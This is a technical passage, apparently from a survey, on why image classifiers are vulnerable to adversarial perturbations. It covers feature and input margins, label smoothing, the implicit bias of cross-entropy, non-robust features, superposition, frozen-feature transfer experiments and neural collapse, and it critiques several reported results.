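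Softer training labels limit the growth in feature length. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy keeps falling as correctly classified features get longer. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the other classes, so very long features raise the loss. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet with each method and measured the root mean square of the feature entries. They also measured the cosine between each feature vector and the point in feature space where its class has the lowest loss.

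| Training | Feature size | Cosine | Success rate of a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary labels | 0.62 | 0.27 | 67.2% |
| label smoothing | 0.29 | 0.32 | 61.6% |
| Mixup | 0.30 | 0.27 | 55.0% |
| CutMix | 0.20 | 0.38 | 55.2% |

Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher cosine. They argue that when features align well with the lowest-loss point, the gradient points towards the origin, so the attack shortens the features instead of moving them across a boundary. Mixup does not fit this explanation, because the attack succeeds least often against it even though its cosine is the same as with ordinary labels. The explanation also concerns the gradient's direction, so an attack aimed at the nearest boundary might do better, as in the three-class example above. These success rates are therefore weak evidence that soft labels increase the input margin.

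### From feature margin to input margin

The inequality that connects the feature margin to the input margin takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that a change δ alters the predicted class. The features must then have crossed a class boundary, so they have moved at least as far as the feature margin m(x). The Lipschitz constant limits how far they can move:

m(x) ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ Lip(g) ‖δ‖

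Dividing by Lip(g) gives ‖δ‖ ≥ m(x) / Lip(g) for every successful change δ, so the input margin is at least this bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues state the same result in terms of logit differences. Neither m(x) nor Lip(g) depends on the attack, so calculating them gives a guarantee before any attack is tried. Some certified networks are based on this guarantee.

How much the bound understates robustness depends mostly on how one obtains Lip(g). Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their guarantee with the size of the change that an actual attack needed, in a network with ordinary training. The guarantee was about 82 times smaller. Multiplying bounds layer by layer overestimated the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 39.9. Using one constant for all inputs, instead of the constant near the given image, added a factor of 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remained between that and the attack. With the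 true Lipschitz constant, the guarantee would have been about half the size of the change the attack needed. These ratios are estimates, because they approximated the true constants with the largest gradients a search could find. Still, the ratios suggest that the feature margin and the sensitivity of the extractor together account for most of the input margin in that network.

Hess and colleagues derive a different bound, from centroids. Let k be the predicted class and j the class after the attack:

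‖δ‖ ≥ ( ‖c_j − c_k‖ − ‖g(x + δ) − c_j‖ − ‖g(x) − c_k‖ ) / Lip(g)

It follows from the triangle inequality, since the path from c_k to c_j through g(x) and g(x + δ) is at least as long as the straight line. The middle term, the distance from the attacked image's features to the new centroid, is a problem because it is unknown before the attack and the attacker can make it large.

Suppose the centroids are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the Lipschitz constant is 1, and an image's features lie exactly at (1, 0). If the attack moves the features to the boundary at (0.5, 0.5), the bound is 1.41 − 0.71 = 0.71, which is the correct feature margin. If it moves them to the boundary at (1.5, 1.5), a distance of 1.58, the bound is 1.41 − 1.58 = −0.17, which is useless because the attack moved the features further than necessary.

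Hess and colleagues infer from the bound that images are easier to attack when their features lie far from their centroid, and they built a classifier, the Gauss network, based on closeness to centroids. The inference is not always true. Features at (3, 0) are 2 units from the centroid (1, 0), so the bound cannot be positive there, but they are 2.12 units from the boundary, three times as far as the centroid is.

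### How much a better arrangement of classes could add

The inequality helps estimate what a redesigned final layer could achieve. Suppose all class means have length 1, each image's features lie at the mean of its class, and the network chooses the nearest mean. The feature margin is then half the distance to the closest other mean. If the means are orthogonal, they are √2 apart and the margin is about 0.707.

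Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, proved that the best possible arrangement is the simplex. The reason is short. For K vectors of length 1, the squared distances over all pairs add up to K² minus the squared length of the vectors' sum, so they total at most K². There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which makes the average squared distance at most 2K/(K − 1), and the smallest distance cannot exceed this average. The feature margin is therefore at most

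√( K / (2(K − 1)) )

and only equal distances between all the means reach that limit. Hess and colleagues write that orthogonal centroids are the furthest apart, but that is true only if no entry can be negative.

| Classes | Margin, orthogonal means | Margin, simplex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7071 | 1.0000 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.7071 | 0.7454 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.7071 | 0.7107 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7071 | 0.7075 | 0.05% |

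Halving Lip(g) doubles the guaranteed input margin for any number of classes. With ten classes, switching from orthogonal means to a simplex increases this margin about as much as lowering Lip(g) by 5%.

The gain is larger if the network starts from a worse arrangement. Two means of length 1 at an angle of 30° give a margin of only 0.26, and a ten-class simplex would nearly triple it. However, trained networks tend towards a simplex without any redesign, a process called neural collapse. Beggas identifies a similar tendency in cross-entropy itself. Among centred logit vectors of a given length, the loss is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal logits, and the K directions with this property form a simplex. With three classes and a length of √6, the logits (2, −1, −1) give a loss of 0.095, against 0.189 for (1.73, 0, −1.73). This doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches the simplex,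 because the loss also approaches zero in many other directions if the length is unlimited.

The distance between training images also limits the guarantee, however the class means are arranged. Suppose that two training images from different classes are a distance d apart, and that the extractor sends each to its class mean. Then Lip(g) is at least the distance between the two means divided by d. The feature margin is at most half the distance between the means, so the guarantee for these images is at most d/2. Spreading similar classes such as cats and dogs further apart in feature space raises the margin, but it may force the extractor to stretch small differences between images by the same factor. Pang and colleagues' theorem measures robustness as distance in the space where the classes are Gaussian clusters, so when they apply it to learned features, it does not account for this stretching.

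### Whether cross-entropy leaves the boundary too close

*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) argues that training puts the boundary in the wrong place even when the features are well separated. This seems to contradict a well-known theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). The theorem covers a linear classifier without a bias term, trained by gradient descent with the logistic loss on data that some flat boundary separates perfectly. The weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the one with the largest possible margin.

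Because the loss contains an exponential, each example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially with its score as the weights grow, until only the examples closest to the boundary matter. The weight vector becomes a combination of those examples, as in a support vector machine. Convergence is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the gap between the margin and its maximum falls only as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the gap. Soudry and colleagues also note that other optimisers, such as Adam, can favour a different solution.

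The two results are compatible because of the intercept. A common shortcut, also mentioned in the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is to absorb the intercept b into the features by giving every example an extra feature equal to 1. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then approaches the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², while the largest margin in the original space requires the smallest ‖w‖² alone. Gradient descent therefore maximises the margin in the enlarged space, but the margin in the original space may be smaller than the largest possible.

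Nar and colleagues work out the loss when the features have low rank, meaning that they vary in only a few directions. Suppose that along each of several perpendicular directions r_k, every training example of both classes has the same coordinate Δ_k. These directions cannot help to separate the classes. But the solution is a weighted sum of examples, with one class counted negatively, and its intercept B is the same sum of the weights alone. The weight vector therefore has a component BΔ_k along r_k. If γ is the best possible margin, the actual one is at most

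1 / √( 1/γ² + B² Σ Δ_k² )

The extra component tilts the decision boundary towards directions in which the training features never vary. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, but it happens in feature space instead of pixel space.

Nar and colleagues suggest that the margin becomes very poor when ΣΔ_k² is large, but B also depends on the offsets Δ_k. With one example per class, at (11, D) and (9, D), the best boundary has a margin of 1 for any D. Minimising ‖w‖² + b² gives w = (1, −10D/(1 + D²)) and b = −10/(1 + D²), so the margin, 1/‖w‖, approaches 1 as D becomes large.

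| Shared coordinate D | Intercept b | Second weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −9.90 | −0.99 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.99 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.001 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

The margin is smallest when D is about as large as the added constant feature, and a much larger D barely reduces it. The margin also shrinks much only when the examples lie far to one side of the origin compared with the gap between them. Subtracting the average feature vector from every example makes all the Δ_k zero and removes the problem. The defect is real, but it is easy to repair and has little to do with the softmax.

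Whether a tilted boundary matters in practice depends on the features. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network to distinguish planes from horses in CIFAR-10. With gradient descent and momentum, the features before the last layer varied in only two dimensions. With Adam or batch normalisation, 20 of 84 dimensions held almost all the variance. Low-rank features therefore seem common, but a tilted boundary helps an attacker only if changes to the image can push its features in directions where those of the training images do not vary.

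Margin theory is less reassuring for whole networks than for linear layers. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, such as ReLU networks without biases. They defined the normalised margin as the smallest logit gap on the training set divided by the norm of all the weights raised to the same power. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. In their MNIST experiments, the normalised margin rose to about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, and to about 0.0012 when they increased the rate as the loss fell. Robustness was also noticeably better after longer training. *Position* (2026) proposes looking for the same margin growth in the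 features before the last layer of more complex models.

This margin measures the logits relative to the size of the weights, and it need not match the distance from an image to the boundary. Lyu and Li prove that training approaches certain conditions, and the non-robust networks of Vardi and colleagues satisfy those conditions. A network can therefore maximise this margin while images still lie close to the boundary.

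### Training on differences between classes

Nar and colleagues' remedy, differential training, uses pairs of examples from opposite classes. For a linear classifier the loss is

Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−w · (x_i − y_j)))

where x_i runs over one class and y_j over the other. Any coordinate that all the examples share cancels in x_i − y_j, so w gains no component along it. Gradient descent then does converge to the direction with the largest margin, and one can place the intercept halfway between the classes afterwards.

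The obvious version for a neural network replaces x_i and y_j with their features. Nar and colleagues tried it and found that it failed to give a large margin in the input space. Their explanation is that nothing in this loss keeps Lip(g) small, so a large feature margin is of little use. They switched to a squared loss,

Σ_i Σ_j (w · g(x_i) − w · g(y_j) − 1)²

because they expected gradient descent to find extractors with smaller Lipschitz constants under squared losses.

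This network correctly classified 94.65% of unaltered test images of planes and horses, compared with 93.65% with cross-entropy. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, both required much larger changes to fool it. Its accuracy under PGD was nearly the same on training and test images.

The experiment supports the claim in the paper's title less strongly than its results suggest. The version that corrected only the feature margin failed, and the version that worked also changed the form of the loss. Nar and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary squared loss without pairs, so the contribution of the pairing is unknown. They also did not test the network against an attack designed for its unusual loss. They concede that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy, and their explanation for the squared version's success involves the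 feature extractor.

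## Controlled experiments on data, class vectors and classifiers

Nar and colleagues' experiment changed more than one thing at once. Other experiments keep most of the classifier fixed and vary only the training images, the number of dimensions available to the class vectors, or one of the network's two parts.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the vulnerability comes from the data. By a "feature" they mean any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The entries of a network's feature vector are examples. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

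E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to every image:

E[ min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) extends the definitions of useful and robust features to more than two classes.

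Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case of two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same variances. The most accurate classifier is linear, and if the coordinates are independent, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. For example, the first coordinate might have mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second separates the classes better, but an attacker can reverse it with a much smaller change.

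Ilyas and colleagues also proved, for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, that training against l2 attacks leaves the means alone but replaces each variance σ² with a larger one:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √( σ²/λ + σ⁴/4 )

The number λ falls as the perturbation budget grows. The table compares the classifier for λ = 10 with the most accurate classifier and the nearest-centroid classifier.

| Classifier | Weights | Distance from class mean to boundary | Accuracy |
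|---|---|---|---|
| most accurate | 1, 40 | 0.12 | 98.7% |
| trained against attacks, λ = 10 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.77 | 86.4% |
| nearest centroid | 1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 84.4% |

This is the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin describe, but here the tilt is not overfitting. The fragile coordinate predicts the class, so straightening the boundary lowers accuracy by more than twelve points. The example has no feature extractor, so the fragility enters through the linear layer, but only because the data contain a fragile coordinate.

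### Changing only the training images

To test this on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a copy of the CIFAR-10 training set that contained mostly robust features. They first adversarially trained a network g with an l2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, changed it over 1,000 gradient steps until its feature vector was close to g(x), and gave the result x's label. Anything in the starting image that doesn't affect g's feature vector stays there, but is unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they did the same with a set built from an ordinary network's features. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

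| Training images | Training | Unaltered | l2 budget 0.25 | l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| built from the robust network's features | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| built from the ordinary network's features | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The first and third rows use the same kind of final layer, softmax and loss, so cross-entropy training does not by itself make a network completely fragile. The robustness persisted under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. Networks with a different architecture from the original also acquired it, so the images were not simply encoding the first network's weights.

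Still, the third network is far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the shortfall comes from the unusual training images. At a budget of 0.25, a network of this kind was 77% accurate on its own training images, 62% on new images made the same way and 48% on ordinary test images. The method also needs a robust network to begin with, so it only copies robustness from one network to another.

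### Learning from wrong labels

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. They gave each training image a target class, used PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the altered image as the target. An image that still looked like a dog to a person could now be labelled "cat". The target was random in one version of the experiment. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so all images of the same original class got the same wrong label.

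| Network used to alter the images | Accuracy, random targets | Accuracy, next-class targets |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% |

The accuracies are for new networks tested on unaltered images with their correct labels, where guessing would score 10%. The next-class result is more striking because a network that had learned from the visible content would have predicted the next class every time and scored close to zero. The new network predicted the next class for 65.5% of test images when the changes came from the adversarially trained network, but for only 16.2% when they came from an ordinary network.

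In one reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes also carry faint robust cues, and showed that such cues could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on a random-target set. This objection is weaker for the next-class set, where the robust features as a whole point to the wrong answer. In another, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. Non-robust features are therefore not the only source of adversarial examples.

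Another of Goh's replies, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), is more relevant to the final layer. A feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust merely because it combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. A linear layer creates such a mixture when it puts a little weight on a fragile input, and better weights would fix this. Ilyas and colleagues answer that such mixtures cannot explain their results, since a network trained on a useless feature would not classify new images correctly. That seems right for the relabelled sets, but it doesn't show how much of a typical network's vulnerability comes from such mixtures. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they credit the replies with refining their understanding of adversarial examples.

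### More classes than dimensions

A different explanation puts the fragility in how a network stores patterns. Superposition means representing more concepts than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Suppose a feature vector is a sum of concept directions v_i of length 1, each multiplied by its strength a_i. Measuring concept j along its own direction gives

v_j · g(x) = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

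The second term is interference from the other concepts. Usually few concepts are active at once, so the interference is small, but an attacker can activate a combination that never occurs in ordinary images.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a task in which the right answer is always known. The input contains a group of numbers for each of k classes, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes k logits:

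h = W_e x,  z = W_d h

Training uses cross-entropy. The rows of W_d are the class vectors w_c, and in the trained networks the inputs for class c also contribute to h roughly along w_c. The correct class can be recomputed after any change, so an attack counts only if it changes the prediction but not the correct class.

An example with three classes and one input value per class shows how this can happen. In one arrangement that Stevinson and colleagues describe, the class vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The input starts at (0.4, 0.5, 0), for which class 2 is correct, and its third value is then raised to 0.1.

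| Input | Logits | Predicted class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 0.40, 0.50, −0.07 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.03 | 1 | 2 |

Evidence for class 3 counted partly as evidence for class 1 and against class 2. With three perpendicular class vectors, the logits would have been 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the prediction would have stayed correct.

The best attack takes one line to derive. Changing the input by δ changes the gap between target class t and source class s by (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ. For a fixed l2 length, this is largest when δ points along

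W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

Each input of class i therefore changes in proportion to w_i · (w_t − w_s). If the class vectors are all perpendicular and equally long, only the inputs of s and t change. In the example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 changes the three inputs in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41, so the input that changes most belongs to a class that is neither source nor target. This attack widens the gap by 2 per unit of change, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors.

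Overlap does not always help the attacker. If the third vector is (0.71, 0.71) instead, it overlaps equally with the other two, so its share of the best attack is zero and the gap widens by 1.41 again. Both arrangements put three classes into two dimensions, so the angles between the vectors matter as well as the amount of compression.

### How well the toy networks fit the prediction

PGD attacks closely matched the direction predicted by the formula. The average cosine was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the output made almost no difference. In the largest setting, two attacks that do not use the network's gradient also tended toward the predicted direction, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.55.

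These cosines confirm that PGD works as expected, but they are weaker evidence for superposition than they look. In a linear network, the gradient of the logit gap is exactly W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) whether or not the class vectors overlap, so any attack that follows the gradient should produce a perturbation in nearly that direction. The evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability comes from varying k and m.

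When m equalled k, the class vectors were perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial example. In this case, changing the prediction required making another group's sum the largest, which also changes the correct class. The next table shows robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.2.

| Dimensions | k = m | k = 2m | k = 3m | k = 4m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
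| m = 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The scores for k = m are below 100%, presumably because this measure also counts ordinary mistakes and changes that really alter the class. The number of classes alone does not explain the trend, although going along a row adds classes as well as overlap, and more classes might make the task harder to defend for other reasons. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%.

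Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks' internal directions differ only by a rotation, the overlaps between those directions are the same in both, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often the inputs of different classes were active together, and this affected how similarly separately trained networks arranged their class vectors.

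| Inputs active together | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| in fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| in a cycle through all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarities are for six classes in two dimensions, and the transfer rates are for seven classes. Regularities in the data can lead separate networks to the same arrangement, and so to the same weaknesses, which may reconcile superposition with Ilyas and colleagues' account.

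The toy task does not show whether the final layer or the feature extractor is at fault, because W_e and W_d both have to fit k classes into m dimensions and learn nearly the same directions. Keeping the class vectors apart would require a wider feature vector and an extractor that uses all its dimensions. In that respect, the result resembles the feature compression that Gao and colleagues blame.

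### Overlap in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They inserted a linear layer just before the final layer to reduce the features to m dimensions. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they computed two numbers for every other class c. The first is how much the attack changes the logit of c, as estimated from the gradient at the original image. The second is w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depends only on the class vectors. They measured the correlation between the two numbers across classes.

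On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 at m = 2 to 0.16 at m = 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 at m = 20 to 0.34 at m = 100. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend on CIFAR-10. Its correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33, while its accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 94% and 98%.

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the first number in this correlation is approximately w_c · Δ, where Δ is the movement of the features. The correlation reflects how well Δ lines up with w_t − w_s. Features in two dimensions have few other ways to move, which accounts for some of the high value at m = 2. At m = 10, the average absolute cosine between class vectors was 0.12, close to the 0.11 of a ten-class simplex. In a simplex, w_c · (w_t − w_s) is zero for every class other than s and t, so there is little left to predict.

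An appendix to the paper reports how vulnerable the same kind of transformer was at each width to attacks with an l-infinity budget of 2/255. The last column below divides robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy, which gives roughly the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack.

| m | Average overlap | Correlation | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
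| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Cutting the overlap to a fifth raised robust accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, while the share of correct predictions that survived the attack fell. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue against another explanation, that narrow networks are fragile because they have less capacity. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell with m, from 77.2% to 50.2%, while robust accuracy hardly changed. But the same figures are also evidence against overlap between class vectors as the main cause of vulnerability in these transformers. All four networks failed on most attacked images, so a smaller perturbation budget might have revealed a difference between them.

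The same caution applies to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In transformers without the extra layer, increasing it from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of directions that held 95% of the features' variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities. The attacks took on the predicted shape, but the experiment did not include robust accuracy at each setting.

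Class vectors do not always overlap unevenly when there are more classes than dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the class vectors in the narrow layer spread out about evenly, in an order that differed from run to run. They suspect that the consistent patterns in the other networks reflect which classes the networks confuse, such as cats and dogs. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

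### Superposition inside the feature extractor

If superposition matters in real networks, it may matter well below the final layer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied toy networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. These networks have no classes or softmax. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition indirectly, by varying how often each input was active. Rarely active inputs seldom interfere with each other, so a network can store more of them.

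They trained 30 networks, with inputs active between 10% and 100% of the time, and attacked each with a change a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of inputs stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for an attack tailored to single outputs. The one clear exception was that networks became less vulnerable when they stored inputs in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which again suggests that the arrangement matters as well as the amount of overlap.

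Changing how often inputs are active also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis think this should make the sparser networks look more robust. They ran a second experiment that avoids most of the problem, keeping the data the same and training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This reduced superposition. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so adversarial training must have changed something else too.

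Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in real networks, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. They took ResNet-18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with l2 budgets from 0 to 5, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a long, learned list. The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations better, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but activations that vary in fewer ways are also easier to rebuild, however much their directions overlap.

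They also found that PGD raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. This is consistent with strong attacks working by activating many interfering concepts at once, but attacks that work differently might also produce unusual activations.

Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelled training sets differently. They argue that the small changes contain interfering combinations of useful internal circuits, which a new network can learn from. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each encodes it. The experiments with altered images do not show which interpretation is right, because removing fragile patterns from the data also gives a network less to store.

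### New classifiers on frozen features

Replacing one part of a trained network tests more directly where the vulnerability lies. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which has a robust accuracy of about 46%. They reset its last layers to random values, froze the rest, and trained the reset layers on unattacked images.

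When Shafahi and colleagues reset the final linear layer and the normalisation step before it, robust accuracy rose slightly. As they reset more of the network's 17 blocks, robustness held at first and then dropped suddenly. An ordinary softmax classifier, trained in the standard way, was therefore enough to preserve this network's robustness, which evidently came from adversarial training of the layers below.

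In the next test, Shafahi and colleagues froze the feature extractor of a network trained on one set of images and trained only a new final layer on another set, again without attacks. The second attack in the table uses logit differences instead of the cross-entropy.

| Features learned on | New task | Training of the extractor | Unaltered | PGD | Logit-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
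| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 83.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 72.1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 88.3% | 22.7% | 26.0% |

The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 features and 5/255 for the ImageNet ones. Within each pair, the final layers had the same form and kind of training, and only the extractor differed. The robust extractors kept part of their robustness on a dataset they had not been trained on, while the ordinary extractors had no robustness to transfer.

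Ordinary training can destroy this robustness if it can change the extractor. Shafahi and colleagues retrained a robust CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for moving the features away from their original values. With almost no penalty, the network was 89.1% accurate on unaltered images and 0.6% accurate under PGD. With a strong penalty, these accuracies were 73.4% and 18.6%. The attack and the rest of the loss were the same, so the difference came from how far the features had moved.

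The final layer still matters. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that the robustness of these networks' features depends on which combinations of them the classifier uses. A simple change of classifier made robust networks noticeably more accurate on ordinary images but reduced their robust accuracy by even more. A poor final layer can evidently waste robust features, much as in Goh's mixtures. Shafahi and colleagues' result shows only that ordinary training of the last layer did not waste them in the networks they tested.

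### More elaborate classifiers on ordinary features

Shafahi and colleagues tested the reverse exchange by placing deeper classifiers on a frozen, ordinary ImageNet feature extractor and training them on CIFAR-100. Under PGD, robust accuracy seemed to rise with depth, from 0.00% with a linear layer to 0.31% with three hidden layers and 6.61% with five. They suspected gradient masking, since the deeper classifiers fit the training data perfectly and saturated the softmax. The logit-difference attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%. The same attack barely changed the robust accuracy of deeper classifiers built on robust features.

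Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, report a more hopeful result using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, usually to generate new ones. They added some noise to each CIFAR-10 image and passed it through a frozen diffusion model that had been trained without labels or attacks. They then classified the model's internal features with either a linear layer or an attention layer, whose weights adapt to the input. Under AutoAttack, three linear classifiers scored 4% to 5% and three attention classifiers scored 46% to 56%.

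The AutoAttack scores cannot be right, so this result is not good evidence that a better classifier can safely use features that a linear layer cannot. An image has to survive every attack in AutoAttack to count as correct, so the score should never exceed the score against any one of those attacks. The attention classifier scored 56% against AutoAttack but 44% against the step-adjusting version of PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, and 37% against a simpler repeated-gradient attack. A likely reason is that the classifier adds fresh noise to every image, so a change that works with one sample of noise may fail with the next.

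The linear and attention classifiers in that comparison also used different amounts of noise. When both used the same amount of noise and the same layer of the diffusion model, their robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was as follows:

| Noise step | Linear classifier | Attention classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 2% |
| 30 | 49% | 25% |
| 90 | 35% | 39% |

The linear classifier did far better in two of the three cases, but AutoAttack reduced those two linear classifiers to 4% and 5%. The results differ too much between attacks to rank the two designs. The experiment also adds noise to the input, so even a reliable robustness score would not isolate the effect of the classifier.

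In all of these exchanges, the new classifier was trained on unattacked images. Training it on attacked images while keeping ordinary features frozen would be a fairer test of what a classifier can achieve. Yagoda and colleagues come close to this in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. Their adversarially trained detector with an attention layer had an average precision of 57.0 on unaltered images and 57.2 under an attack on its labels. Because the attack improved the result, it did not find the worst change, and the score is little evidence of robustness. Adversarial training reduced the average precision of a version with simple convolutions from 59.2 to 40.2 on unaltered images and from 36.5 to 33.5 under the same attack.

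Training the classifier also cannot help if an attacker can give a picture of a dog the same feature vector as a picture of a cat, because every classifier that sees only those features must give both pictures the same label. Ilyas and colleagues' control set suggests that ordinary features come close to allowing this. Each image in the set was optimised to match the feature vector of one training image, but still tended to look like the different image from which the optimisation had started. The changes had no fixed size limit, however, so the set cannot be used to estimate how often such a match is possible within 8/255.

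## Measurements of where attacked images land among the classes

Researchers can measure how close real attacks come to giving images of one class the features of another by attacking a network's images and recording where their feature vectors land. The most thorough such measurements build on neural collapse, a pattern in where the features of unattacked images lie.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and during this last phase the features and class vectors settled into a simple pattern. Write μ_k for the mean of class k, μ for the average of all training features, and m_k = μ_k − μ for the centred class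 mean. Two matrices measure the spread within and between classes:

Σ_W = average of (g(x) − μ_k)(g(x) − μ_k)ᵀ over all training images

Σ_B = average of m_k m_kᵀ over all classes

Neural collapse has four parts, which Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, state as limits that a network approaches as training continues:

- Each class shrinks towards its mean: Σ_B† Σ_W → 0. The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, so the spread within classes vanishes relative to the spread between them.
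- The centred means approach a simplex: ‖m_j‖ − ‖m_k‖ → 0, and the cosine between m_j and m_k → −1/(K − 1).
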